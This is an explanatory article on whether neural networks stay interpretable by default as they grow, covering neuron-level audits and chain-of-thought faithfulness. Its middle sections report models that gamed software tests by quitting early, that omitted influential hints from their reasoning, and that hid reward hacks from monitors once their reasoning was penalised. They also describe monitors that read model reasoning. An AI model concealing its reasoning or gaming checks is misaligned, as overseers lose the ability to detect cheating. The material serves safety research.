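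According to Gao, the team reached this conclusion by tracing gradients through the circuit and switching parts of it off, with AI agents doing much of the work. They found that the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object is symmetrical and facing the camera, as cars and photographed dogs often are. The signal then passes to separate circuits that classify cars and dogs. The neurons had looked like dog detectors because the training photographs contain far more dogs than cars.

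The original claim rested on this one circuit, the only one that Cammarata and Olah showed. He has never seen another, and he knows of no other published example with the right shape. If his re-reading holds, the best-known evidence for superposition in vision is gone. That wouldn't show that superposition never happens, because Elhage and colleagues produced it deliberately in toy networks, and his re-reading doesn't affect those results.

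### Retraining InceptionV1

Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames the architecture, which he says made the later layers "overflow", and weak tools, which made the neurons look harder to interpret than they were. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural changes that engineers now use to help deep layers learn. He finds 99 to 100 per cent of the retrained network's last-layer neurons easy to interpret, and calls it the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands.

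Better tools explain some of the improvement in readability, since Gao reports that the original network also looks considerably more readable with them. The change of design also seems to matter, because the deep layers still came out messy when Cammarata retrained the original architecture. However, the judgments of "messy" and "easily interpretable" come from the researcher whose hypothesis is being tested.

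*A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1*, an older article on the same network, fits this account. It describes some messy units near the input and suggests that the training signal reached the early layers poorly, since it has to travel backwards through every layer above, though the article notes that there is no way to know. InceptionV1 also predates batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, and the training algorithm Adam, both of which make deep networks much easier to train well. Messy neurons may therefore be the result of poor training.

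Cammarata then trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. He found them broadly readable at every size, but their neurons stood for different things as size changed. A small version might have one car neuron that covers many kinds of car, while a larger version has several, each for a more specific kind. On this account, a network that runs short of neurons uses coarser concepts rather than combining unrelated ones in the same neuron.

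Gao describes a harsher test in which one of InceptionV1's layers was cut from 480 neurons to ten and the network was retrained from scratch. All ten neurons were interpretable and responded to a broader range of features, whereas superposition would predict badly muddled neurons. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten earlier detectors for curves at different angles.

This network merged its concepts, whereas Elhage and colleagues' toy network packed five features into two dimensions as a pentagon. Differences between the two tasks could explain this. The toy network had to recover five unrelated features exactly, so it couldn't replace them with a coarser concept. Curves at different angles are closely related, and a network that only has to classify photographs can often confuse them with little loss of accuracy. Curves are also common, and common features didn't share neurons in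 the toy experiments either. The squeezed layer is therefore good evidence about related and frequent features, but weak evidence about the millions of rare and unrelated facts that a language model stores.

Gao also reports a bolder claim that Cammarata made while answering questions online. He said that models that perform better are easier to interpret, and cited older convolutional networks, newer ones and transformers. This would contradict the common fear that models become harder to interpret as they grow. But those designs differ in much besides performance, and his own experiment on size supports a more modest claim, that one image network stayed readable across a 300-fold change in size. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had also tested people on nine vision models and reported in 2023 that scale alone didn't improve interpretability.

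### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Many neurons look as if they combine things arbitrarily. Cammarata explains this appearance with what he calls recursive generalization. A neuron first detects one thing, then comes to detect related things during training, and each of those can lead to more. His main example is a language-model neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and then "do it yourself", a phrase that doesn't contain "iy".

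Each step between these makes sense on its own, because "diy" contains the letters and stands for "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the first and last would still call the neuron polysemantic. Gao gives a longer example from vision, in which a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers comes to respond to other yellow things by one route, to round things by another, and eventually to broccoli by way of dogs in flower fields.

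The two theories differ on how much researchers can learn from which features share a neuron. Under superposition, the network could have packed its features in many almost equally good ways, so the fact that two of them share a neuron reveals little. Under recursive generalization, they share it for a reason that researchers can hope to find. Cammarata thinks this difference matters more than how many jobs neurons have.

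A clever person can connect almost any two things in four or five steps, so if every odd pairing counts as a chain with missing middle links, no observation could contradict the theory. The theory is testable because it predicts the order in which the links form. If it is right, copies of a model saved during training should show "iy" first, then "diy", then the full phrase. Cammarata had the idea in 2021, before he had watched neurons develop. He says he has since done so and the pattern holds wherever he has looked. A fair test would have someone guess the missing links before opening the saved copies, and would include random pairings as a control.

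Even if the history is true, a researcher who wants to predict when the "iy" neuron will fire still needs to know all of its branches. The theory gives a reason to expect those branches to make sense, but there may be many of them.

### Ninety per cent of neuron poles

Cammarata's best-known number is about language models. In the simple networks described so far, a neuron's output is either positive or zero. In many current language models it can also be negative, and each sign can carry its own meaning. Each sign is one "pole" of the neuron, as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply to the essay, explains. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, Cammarata estimates the following:

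| Share of neuron poles | Finding |
|---|---|
| About 90 per cent | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
| About 7 per cent | Two related jobs |
| About 2–4 per cent | Not yet understood |

He found roughly the same results in mixture-of-experts models as in dense models, which run all their neurons on every piece of text. This is mildly surprising because Elhage and colleagues had expected mixture-of-experts models to show less superposition. He also reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

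The figures from 2023 were much lower. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* scored neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron got zero, which meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In the same year, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The gap between 2 per cent and the 90 per cent reported three years later doesn't show how much more readable networks became, because the models, the tools and the definition of success all changed, and no single change accounts for it.

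Cammarata himself warns that the definition matters a great deal. Much depends on how far down a neuron's activation range the auditor looks. For example, Qwen3-32B has a neuron for the *Titanic* that also responds weakly to stories of other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Its Donald Trump neuron also responds weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him.

Two auditors can measure the same neuron correctly and still disagree about whether it has one job, because they use different cutoffs, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that the *Titanic* neuron is active on 1,000 texts. Twenty are about the ship, with activations from 8 to 10. Another 180 are about other voyages, with activations from 2 to 4, and the remaining 800 are about old machinery, with activations below 2. An auditor who counts everything above half the maximum keeps only the twenty texts about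 the *Titanic* and concludes that the neuron has one job. An auditor who takes the most active fifth keeps 200 texts, 180 of which are about other voyages.

Cammarata would rather trust the ranges that a network learns than impose one rule on every neuron. That is reasonable for exploring a model, but it gives an auditor a good deal of freedom. Auditors also have to decide whether, for instance, similar idioms in two languages count as one job or two. Tools can err in the other direction, making a neuron look more mixed than it is. One tool used only the text before each of the *Titanic* neuron's activations, so it listed unrelated jobs where the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" came next. In smaller samples that he examined more closely, Cammarata estimates that nearer 97 per cent of neurons aren't arbitrary mixtures, counting only strong activations. He says he kept a score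 in the essay because early readers felt lost without one, and that it should be treated as a rough guide.

The 90 per cent figure counts poles, and each neuron has two. If the other 10 per cent are spread at random, 81 per cent of neurons (0.9 × 0.9) have one main job at each pole, and the two jobs may differ. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million of these neurons, so the 2–4 per cent of poles that nobody yet understands number roughly 65,000 to 130,000.

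Goodfire has since published a technical companion to the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Support has also come from elsewhere. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study for Anthropic, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases sampled. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that transformers compress features in the channel that carries information between layers, but not in the neurons, where the interference would be too great.

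Other researchers were unimpressed. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Nanda found it interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture significantly. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of leading models' inner workings.

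Hilton's and Cammarata's figures can both be true, though they seem to contradict each other. A person may be able to briefly describe nine in ten neuron poles and still have almost no idea how millions of neurons together produce a legal argument or a proof. *Media Monitor* reports that Cammarata accepts part of this, saying that some people have taken his claims too far and that it remains open how much combinations of neurons matter.

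### Does a better architecture count as "by default"?

InceptionV1 became readable only after someone changed its design. A skeptic could say that its interpretability was therefore designed, and that Cammarata has proved Madsen and colleagues right.

The gain in interpretability counts as arising by default because engineers did not make the changes to aid understanding. They adopted them because deep layers learned better that way, and Cammarata describes the gain as unintended. ConvNeXt, a modern image network built for accuracy, is a better example than Cammarata's own retrained network, which he built while investigating why InceptionV1 was hard to read. Gao reports that more than 99 per cent of the neurons in ConvNeXt's last layer are readable too.

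But some improvements to training make neurons harder to read as a side effect. Bau and colleagues found in 2017 that batch normalization, which engineers adopted because it makes training easier, reduced the number of readable detectors in the network they tested. They suggested that batch normalization makes it easier for training to rotate features away from single units. A developer who watches only the loss would have no reason to notice the change.

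Comparisons between old and new models are difficult to interpret because larger models tend to be newer, with better architectures and training. A large model may have clean neurons because of its design rather than its size. The 300-fold experiment is valuable because it varied the size of a single design. To support the same conclusion about language models, researchers would need a family of models that share an architecture and training recipe, and a threshold, set before they look at the results, for deciding that a neuron has "one job".

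## The case that models explain themselves in written reasoning

Anyone can read what a language model writes, without the special tools and patience needed to study its neurons. Current models often write out long working in ordinary language before answering a hard problem. Researchers call this text the chain of thought. If it shows how the model reached its answer, then large models already explain themselves without having been designed to.

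### Why the working is readable

A transformer has a fixed number of layers and runs through them once for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that this depth limits how far a model can get in a single pass, and that even leading models can't solve a complex problem in one pass. They get around the limit by writing down an intermediate result, which becomes part of the input for the next pass. Suppose a model has 100 layers and each can do one step of a calculation. The model can't do 300 steps that each depend on the last before it writes a token, but it can do them over several tokens if it writes down its intermediate results.

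People can read the notes models write because, in the first stage of training, models learn to predict text written by people. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) say this gives models a strong "natural language prior", so they mostly use words in their working as people do. The paper is a joint statement by about forty researchers, many of them at competing AI companies.

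Developers then train many models further with reinforcement learning. The model writes out its reasoning, gives an answer and receives a reward if the answer is right. In the basic version, nobody grades the reasoning, so training shapes it much as it shapes the activations of a hidden layer, according to whether it helps produce right answers. Developers want long reasoning because it improves performance, so its readability is a by-product.

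Korbak and colleagues make the strongest case for trusting written reasoning. In a transformer, information can move from a late layer back to an early one only if the model writes something and reads it back. Any calculation with enough steps that must happen in order therefore has to pass through the text. For such tasks, the written reasoning is a necessary part of the computation.

On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning merely because it tends to, so the argument doesn't guarantee that it will. Even on hard tasks, the argument guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears in the text, and the words may not have their usual meanings. Korbak and colleagues accept these limits. They recommend the chain of thought as an extra safety check, for which an incomplete record can be good enough. An applicant who wants to know why a lender turned her down needs a fuller record,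 because the missing part may be the reason.

### Changing a step and watching the answer

One way to test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning is to alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the answer probably didn't depend on the altered part. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) recounts how Tamera Lanham and colleagues ran this test in 2023 by cutting chains of thought short, inserting mistakes and rewording them. On many tasks, the larger models' answers depended less on their written reasoning, which looks like direct evidence that this kind of explanation gets worse with scale.

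A more innocent explanation is that capable models may not need the written steps. A child needs to write down the steps of 17 × 6 but an accountant may not, so an error in the written steps wouldn't change the accountant's answer. The measurements also didn't account for the models' habit of favoring particular answer options. Xin reports that Oliver Bentham and colleagues corrected for this when they repeated the test on three families of models in 2024. Small models then looked far less unfaithful, and the corrected score followed accuracy so closely that it may have measured ability instead of faithfulness.

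Xin's own experiment gets round some of this by using a task in which every correct step is known. A model has to track four letters in four boxes through as many as 24 swaps, writing out the full arrangement after each swap. Xin replaced one arrangement with a wrong but possible one and let the model continue. Here is a short invented example, with the letters in the order of their boxes:

| Step | Correct working | Working with an altered step |
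|---|---|---|
| Start | A B C D | A B C D |
| Swap boxes 1 and 2 | B A C D | B A C D |
| Swap boxes 2 and 3 | B C A D | D C A B (altered) |
| Swap boxes 3 and 4 | B C D A | D C B A |
| Swap boxes 1 and 4 | A C D B | A C B D |

A model that relies on its written reasoning will follow the altered line and end with A C B D, while one that tracks the boxes internally could ignore that line and still end with A C D B.

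Xin ran 25 open models through this test and also asked them for the answer with no working. These are the results for the finished versions of Qwen3, a family that covers a wide range of sizes. Guessing would be right about 4 per cent of the time.

| Qwen3 model, parameters | Followed the altered step | Right without working, two swaps | Right without working, four or more swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
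| 0.6 billion | 18% | 9% | 4% |
| 1.7 billion | 85% | 23% | 5% |
| 4 billion | 91% | 46% | 5% |
| 8 billion | 94% | 45% | 5% |
| 14 billion | Nearly 100% | 58% | 4% |

Larger models relied more on their written reasoning, the opposite of what Lanham and colleagues had found. Xin suggests that the results differ because they come from different kinds of task. Written reasoning may be redundant when a model can solve the whole problem internally, but when it can't, as with four or more swaps here, a larger model uses its written reasoning more consistently.

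Part of the rise reflects how well models track the boxes, because a model that can't keep track of them will also fail to carry an altered arrangement forward. Across all 25 models, the correlation between following the alteration and getting the steps right was 0.99. Xin therefore looked only at problems where the model's working was correct up to the alteration. The smallest finished Qwen3 model still followed the change only 44 per cent of the time, against nearly 100 per cent for the largest. But this control is incomplete, because a weak model can get the early swaps right and then make a mistake on a later one, which counts as a failure to follow the change.

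The last two columns are easier to interpret. No model could do four swaps without writing, so the text was necessary there. With two swaps, models needed it less as they got larger. Whether larger models need written reasoning more or less will therefore depend on whether people give them harder problems.

Xin also compared finished models with their "base" versions, which had not yet gone through the later training that makes a model follow instructions. Among models with at least 4 billion parameters, the two versions differed by less than three percentage points on problems with correct early working. So the later training didn't cause the reliance. However, the prompt showed each model exactly how to lay out its working, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a model would write readable working without being shown how. Xin switched off Qwen3's long reasoning mode, and the largest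 model tested was very small by today's standards.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) finds little connection between a model's size and how often it needs its written steps on other tasks. Two mixture-of-experts models, MiniMax and Qwen3.5-122B, each use 10 billion parameters per token, but the steps were necessary in 37 per cent of cases for MiniMax and in none for Qwen. In this sample, reinforcement learning on reasoning predicted how often models needed the steps better than size did, although Grok and Gemini didn't fit the pattern.

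### Hints that the working leaves out

A model's answer can depend on its written steps and also on something they don't mention. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues looked for such omissions by planting a bias in the prompt. For instance, a tester can arrange the worked examples so that the right option is always (a), then see whether the model becomes more likely to choose (a) on a new question. Xin reports that such biases changed models' answers without appearing in their reasoning.

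Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic extended the test to models trained to reason at length, as the company describes in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). They asked a model each question twice, the second time with a hint about the answer, and kept the cases in which the model switched its answer to match the hint. The hint had evidently influenced those answers, so a complete account would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about one time in four, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026).

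That is a poor record for an explanation, though it doesn't contradict the argument from necessity. A model can copy a hinted answer with hardly any calculation, so it doesn't need to write the hint down. These tests measure whether models tend to write down what influenced them. That is what matters to a rejected loan applicant, because an improper influence on the decision, such as her postcode, may also need no calculation.

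Newer models do better in some tests, and size matters little. In *Lie to Me* (2026), Richard Young compared twelve open reasoning models, using another AI model to judge whether their reasoning acknowledged the hint. A straight-line relation with size accounts for only 7 per cent of the variation in their scores. The sizes below count the parameters used to process each piece of text.

| Model | Parameters in use | Acknowledged the hint |
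|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.1 billion | 84.9% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 7 billion | 56.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 32 billion | 56.3% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 32 billion | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 37 billion | 89.9% |

The two 32-billion-parameter models score 25 points apart. Within the OLMo family, the larger model scores much higher, but two models can't establish a trend, especially when they come from different releases. Xin summarizes Young's results as showing that training method and model family predict the score better than parameter count does.

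Peter Hase and Christopher Potts made a cleaner comparison, within the Qwen3 family, in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026). They had a second model, the monitor, read the reasoning and judge whether a planted cue had influenced the answer. Their score combines the monitor's success on both kinds of case:

score = √(share of influenced answers it caught × share of uninfluenced answers it cleared)

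A monitor that flags every answer scores zero because it clears none. Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 235 billion parameters both scored 35 per cent, so a nearly sixty-fold increase in size made no difference without further training. A monitor that never raised a false alarm would get that score by catching one influenced answer in eight, so neither model's reasoning was much help in detecting influenced answers. Hase and Potts then trained the models to write more faithful reasoning, which raised the small model's score to 61 per cent and the large model's to 70 per cent.

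### Asking the model how it did it

People often ask a model for an answer without written reasoning, then ask it to explain that answer. The answer can't depend on an explanation written after it, so the argument from necessity gives no reason to trust the explanation.

A model's written explanation can differ from the computation it performed. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the standard school method of adding the ones and carrying the one. The model had learned to add separately from learning how people explain addition.

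But models can sometimes report on their internal states. In a later experiment, published in October 2025, Lindsey inserted the activation pattern for a known concept into a model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, detected and named the concept in about a fifth of trials at the most favorable settings. Since the concept appeared nowhere in the prompt, these reports must have depended on the internal state. The most capable models tended to do best, so this ability may improve with scale, but an operator couldn't rely on it at this success rate.

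### Complete, legible and long

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways that reading a chain of thought can fail. The text may lack the relevant information, it may present the information in a form that is hard to follow, or the reader may draw the wrong conclusion from a clear statement. Tests with hints mostly concern missing information, and other researchers have tried to measure legibility.

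In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind had a language model rate reasoning for legibility (whether a person could follow it) and coverage (whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer). Leading models of the time scored high on hard benchmarks. But a strong model tends to rate legibility too generously. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that reasoning can make sense line by line and still skip steps that only a strong model could fill in. If the rated reasoning skipped such steps, the high scores are weak evidence that a loan officer could follow it.

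A more demanding method is to give a reader part of the reasoning and see whether it can predict the rest. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) does this with school arithmetic. The reader sees only the start of the working, not the problem. For example, the working might say that a baker made 36 muffins in the morning and "36 / 2 =" in the afternoon, then break off. A reader that follows the reasoning should continue with 18 and then a total of 54. The readers can be of any strength, so this method could show whether larger models' reasoning gets harder for weaker models to follow.

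*Monitoring Monitorability*, a study by researchers at OpenAI, found that longer chains of thought were typically easier to monitor, meaning that a second model reading them could better identify particular aspects of the first model's behavior. Leading models were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable, and monitors that read the reasoning did better than those that saw only actions. In an example from earlier OpenAI research, reported by Naru News, a model quit software tests early so that it seemed to have passed. A monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60 per cent of cases, while one that also read its reasoning caught 95 per cent.

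Length also makes written reasoning harder for people to use. Sarkar argued that a useful explanation has a maximum length, and a model that writes fifty pages before it answers has gone well past that limit. In practice, other models do most of the reading, and people see what those models flag. This works well enough for catching cheating, but a person who wants to understand one decision depends on a summary and has to ask whether the summary, too, is faithful.

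### Models that need to write less

The argument from necessity weakens as models become able to do more before they write anything. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues studied what increases that ability. One cause was lower perplexity in the base model. Perplexity is another way of writing the loss:

perplexity = e^loss

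A model that gives every correct next piece of text a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Training on text lowers the loss and therefore the perplexity. The goal of ordinary training is thus associated with a growing ability to do without written reasoning. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for this link and argues that every leading lab should publish its own figures.

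Wang and colleagues found that some architectural changes had the same effect. They also found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make a model better able to control what it writes in its chain of thought. They call both measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but they expect reading the chain of thought to become less effective as models get more intelligent. This is the best support in the research on written reasoning for the claim that, by default, models explain themselves less well as they get larger. Xin's results fit this claim, since the largest models in that study had begun to do two swaps internally, although they still could not do four without the text.

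In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved OpenAI's Astra model but would make it reveal less of its thinking. The reported technique, an architecture called recurrent depth, runs information through the same layers repeatedly so the model can do more steps before it writes. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said that if the report was true it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (Hashim). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company is committed to keeping the chain of thought interpretable (Kahn 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*). Both men had signed Korbak and colleagues' paper, which warned about such architectures a year earlier.

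OpenAI's own tests confirmed some of the worry. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes Astra's system card, in which OpenAI acknowledges that the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehavior than that of earlier models. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening in the models it tests before release. But newer models differ from older ones in architecture and training as well as size, so neither finding isolates the effect of scale.

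### Training on the written reasoning

Training can also make a model's written reasoning less informative even when the model still needs it. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes an example from *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model of that name. To estimate what happens when training acts directly on written reasoning, Google analyzed an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. It looked at reward hacks, which are ways to score well without doing the task as intended, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

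Over the run, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent, but words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in its reasoning. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was going away. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. Talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. The reasoning under pressure still had some value, because the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts at the end. If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, the number it mentioned fell by only about a tenth, and much of the 61 per cent drop came from the model writing less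 about each one.

OpenAI has reported that it accidentally graded the reasoning of several released models during training. It found no clear sign that this made the reasoning harder to monitor, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. A little grading of this kind may therefore do little harm. But in earlier OpenAI research that Naru News describes, when researchers penalized a model for what it wrote in its reasoning, the model cheated less often but didn't stop, and it no longer mentioned the cheating in its reasoning.

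Readable reasoning is a by-product of learning from human text and of having to store intermediate results, and ordinary training doesn't specifically reward keeping it readable. Developers could try to protect it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that training for monitorability improves it, including in models where it had declined, but researchers don't yet know how well those gains last through further training. If developers have to train for readable reasoning to keep it, it no longer arises by default.

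## Does readability rise or fall with model size?

Theory doesn't clearly predict how size affects readability, because a larger network has more neurons but may also learn more features. Several groups have therefore measured readability at different model sizes, first in image models and then in language models.

### Which photograph excites the unit?

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, first tested whether scale makes vision models easier to interpret. They had reasons to think it might. Models trained on more data make decisions more like people's, and a large model has room for more of its features to have their own units. A unit here is a single neuron or, in a convolutional network, one detector applied across the whole image.

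In each trial, a participant sees nine reference images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly, and has to pick which of two new photographs activates it more. If the nine strong images all show dogs' snouts and one of the new photographs shows a dog, the choice is easy. A unit's score is the share of correct choices, so a unit that nobody understands should score about 50 per cent.

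The nine models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some pairs differed mainly in their training data. For example, one ResNet-50 was trained on about a million photographs and another on 400 million. Zimmermann and his colleagues drew about 84 units at random from each model, choosing a layer first and then a unit within it, so that layers with many units wouldn't dominate the sample. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and about 76,000 of those responses passed every quality check.

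With real photographs as references, every model scored around 80 per cent, and most differences between models were not statistically significant. Neither more parameters nor more training data helped. None of the eight newer models was easier to read than GoogLeNet, and the most modern designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformers, did slightly worse. The models' accuracy at classifying photographs ranged from about 60 to 85 per cent, but the more accurate ones weren't more readable. All the models scored lower when the references were artificial images made by feature visualization, and these scores tended to fall as classification accuracy rose.

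An 80 per cent score also overstates how well participants understood the units, because the two test photographs came from the extremes of each unit's range. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment on the two ResNet-50s with less extreme photographs, drawn from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations. Scores dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, where a photograph still activates the unit more strongly than 99 in 100 others do, and with artificial references they fell almost to chance.

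The harder test would be unfair if the photographs that excited a unit less strongly did so for a reason the reference images didn't show. The researchers looked for separate peaks in the units' activations and found a single smooth distribution. This only partly settles the concern, because several overlapping causes can also produce a smooth curve. Either way, participants had learned what excites a unit most, which is much less than knowing how it responds to ordinary pictures.

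### Scoring 70 million units without participants

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly seven thousand units this way would cost about $25,000. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that compares images. It uses a similarity measure that its makers had tuned to match human judgments. Let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a test photograph q and a set of reference images E. The program's probability of choosing correctly is

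p = σ(α × {[s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)]})

where plus signs mark images that activate the unit strongly and minus signs mark those that activate it weakly. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and α sets how confident the program is. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 such choices.

The scores matched the human results well. The correlation was 0.98 across the nine models and 0.80 across individual units. The researchers estimated that noise in the human data limited the unit-level correlation to 0.82 at most. They then used the program to pick the 42 most and 42 least readable untested units in each of two models. As predicted, 236 new participants found the first group easy and the second hard.

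The team scored the readability of more than 70 million units in 835 image models. Most models averaged between 0.80 and 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest average. More accurate models tended to be less readable, with a correlation of about −0.5. The most readable units scored about the same in every model, and most of the difference between models came from the least readable ones. The models with the widest spread of scores had a distinct group of units near chance, so a low average can mean that a model has more unreadable units rather than that all its units are slightly less readable.

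This comparison uses accuracy, which is a poor stand-in for size because newer designs and longer training also raise it. The same paper tracks a ResNet-50, whose size stays fixed, through 100 passes over its training data. The network's average score jumped to about 0.93 after the first pass, then declined as accuracy improved. The researchers suspect that the network first learned simple detectors for colors and basic shapes, then replaced them with more complex ones that people find harder to recognize. If so, better models are less readable partly because they have learned more, and a small model trained for longer would also become less readable.

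Units in wider layers, which have more units side by side, scored higher on readability on average, as the superposition hypothesis predicts. Zimmermann and colleagues take this as a hint that developers could improve readability by widening layers instead of adding more of them. But width may be correlated with other factors, such as a layer's position in the network, and nobody had varied width alone. Liu and colleagues noted that the largest language models seem to have grown mainly by adding layers, which would be the less helpful direction if widening does improve readability.

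Other automated measures give the opposite result for some models. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) scores units by how clear, alike and unmixed their example images look. Vision transformers usually scored poorly, as in the human study, but so did smaller and weaker convolutional networks. Whether larger convolutional networks seem more readable therefore depends partly on the measure used.

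### Choosing by elimination

Participants in the two-image task can succeed without understanding the unit. If the weak references are full of corn and one of the test photographs shows corn, the other photograph must be the answer. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested how much this matters by replacing the nine strong references with images from the middle of the unit's range, which give almost no information about what activates it. Participants should then have scored 50 per cent, but they scored 60.0 per cent on ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent on the vision transformer ViT-B/32.

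The shortcut helps more with some models than with others, so it can change their ranking. In the original study, ResNet-50 scored 83 per cent and ViT-B/32 scored 80. Relative to each model's own baseline, ResNet-50 gains 23 points and ViT-B/32 gains about 26, which puts ViT-B/32, the larger model, ahead. Differences of a few points between the nine models are therefore too small to rely on, and this reversal doesn't show that larger models are more readable.

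The automated score has the same weakness, because its formula also rewards a wrong photograph for resembling the weak references. The similarities in this table are invented:

| Unit | Right photo to strong references | Right photo to weak references | Wrong photo to strong references | Wrong photo to weak references | Total in braces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear theme | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
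| No theme | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Both units get the same score. In the second case, the correct photograph is no more similar to the strong references than to the weak ones, and the program succeeds only by ruling out the other photograph.

Colin and colleagues then designed tasks that participants couldn't solve by elimination. One group saw the images that activated a feature most strongly, with heatmaps showing where it was active, and clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new photograph. A click no better than chance scores 50. Another group described the feature in their own words, and the researchers measured how far the descriptions agreed. The features came from sparse autoencoders, not single neurons, and only from the end of each model. After quality checks, the team had about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

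| Model | Training | Pointing score | Agreement between descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled photographs | 80.3 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B | Labelled photographs | 86 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2 | General-purpose | 71 | 0.433 |
| DINOv3 | General-purpose | 79.6 | 0.458 |
| CLIP | General-purpose | 79.7 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP | General-purpose | 71.4 | 0.443 |

ViT-B, a larger version of ViT-S with layers twice as wide, did better on both of these measures. On a third, which checks how well the descriptions fit the images, the two were level. This is one of the few comparisons of two sizes of the same design, and it gives no sign that readability falls with size, though a single pair can't establish a trend. The four general-purpose models are about as big as ViT-B but were all harder to read, so training can matter more than size.

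Colin and colleagues conclude that readability is unrelated to how capable a model is, since none of its correlations with performance was statistically significant. This is weak evidence, because they tested only six models, and a study that small would usually miss a correlation of about −0.5, the value found across 835 models. Their results are consistent with that value, as all six correlations with classification and segmentation (dividing a picture into labelled regions) were negative, between −0.48 and −0.77.

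Features were more readable when they were active in a small, definite part of the picture. A pointing task naturally favors such features, but people also described them better. The 2023 study found no similar pattern in single units, so the pattern may hold only for features that an autoencoder has separated. Participants' confidence was a poor guide, since they felt surest about DINOv2, which came last on both measures in the table.

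### Why GoogLeNet wins and still has an unreadable layer

GoogLeNet is the same network as InceptionV1. Cammarata found almost none of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, and reports that later architectural improvements made nearly all of them readable. This is hard to reconcile with the human study, where no newer model beat GoogLeNet, and the automated one, where GoogLeNet came first out of 835. Gao reports that more than 99 per cent of ConvNeXt's last-layer neurons are readable, but a ConvNeXt did worse than GoogLeNet with human participants.

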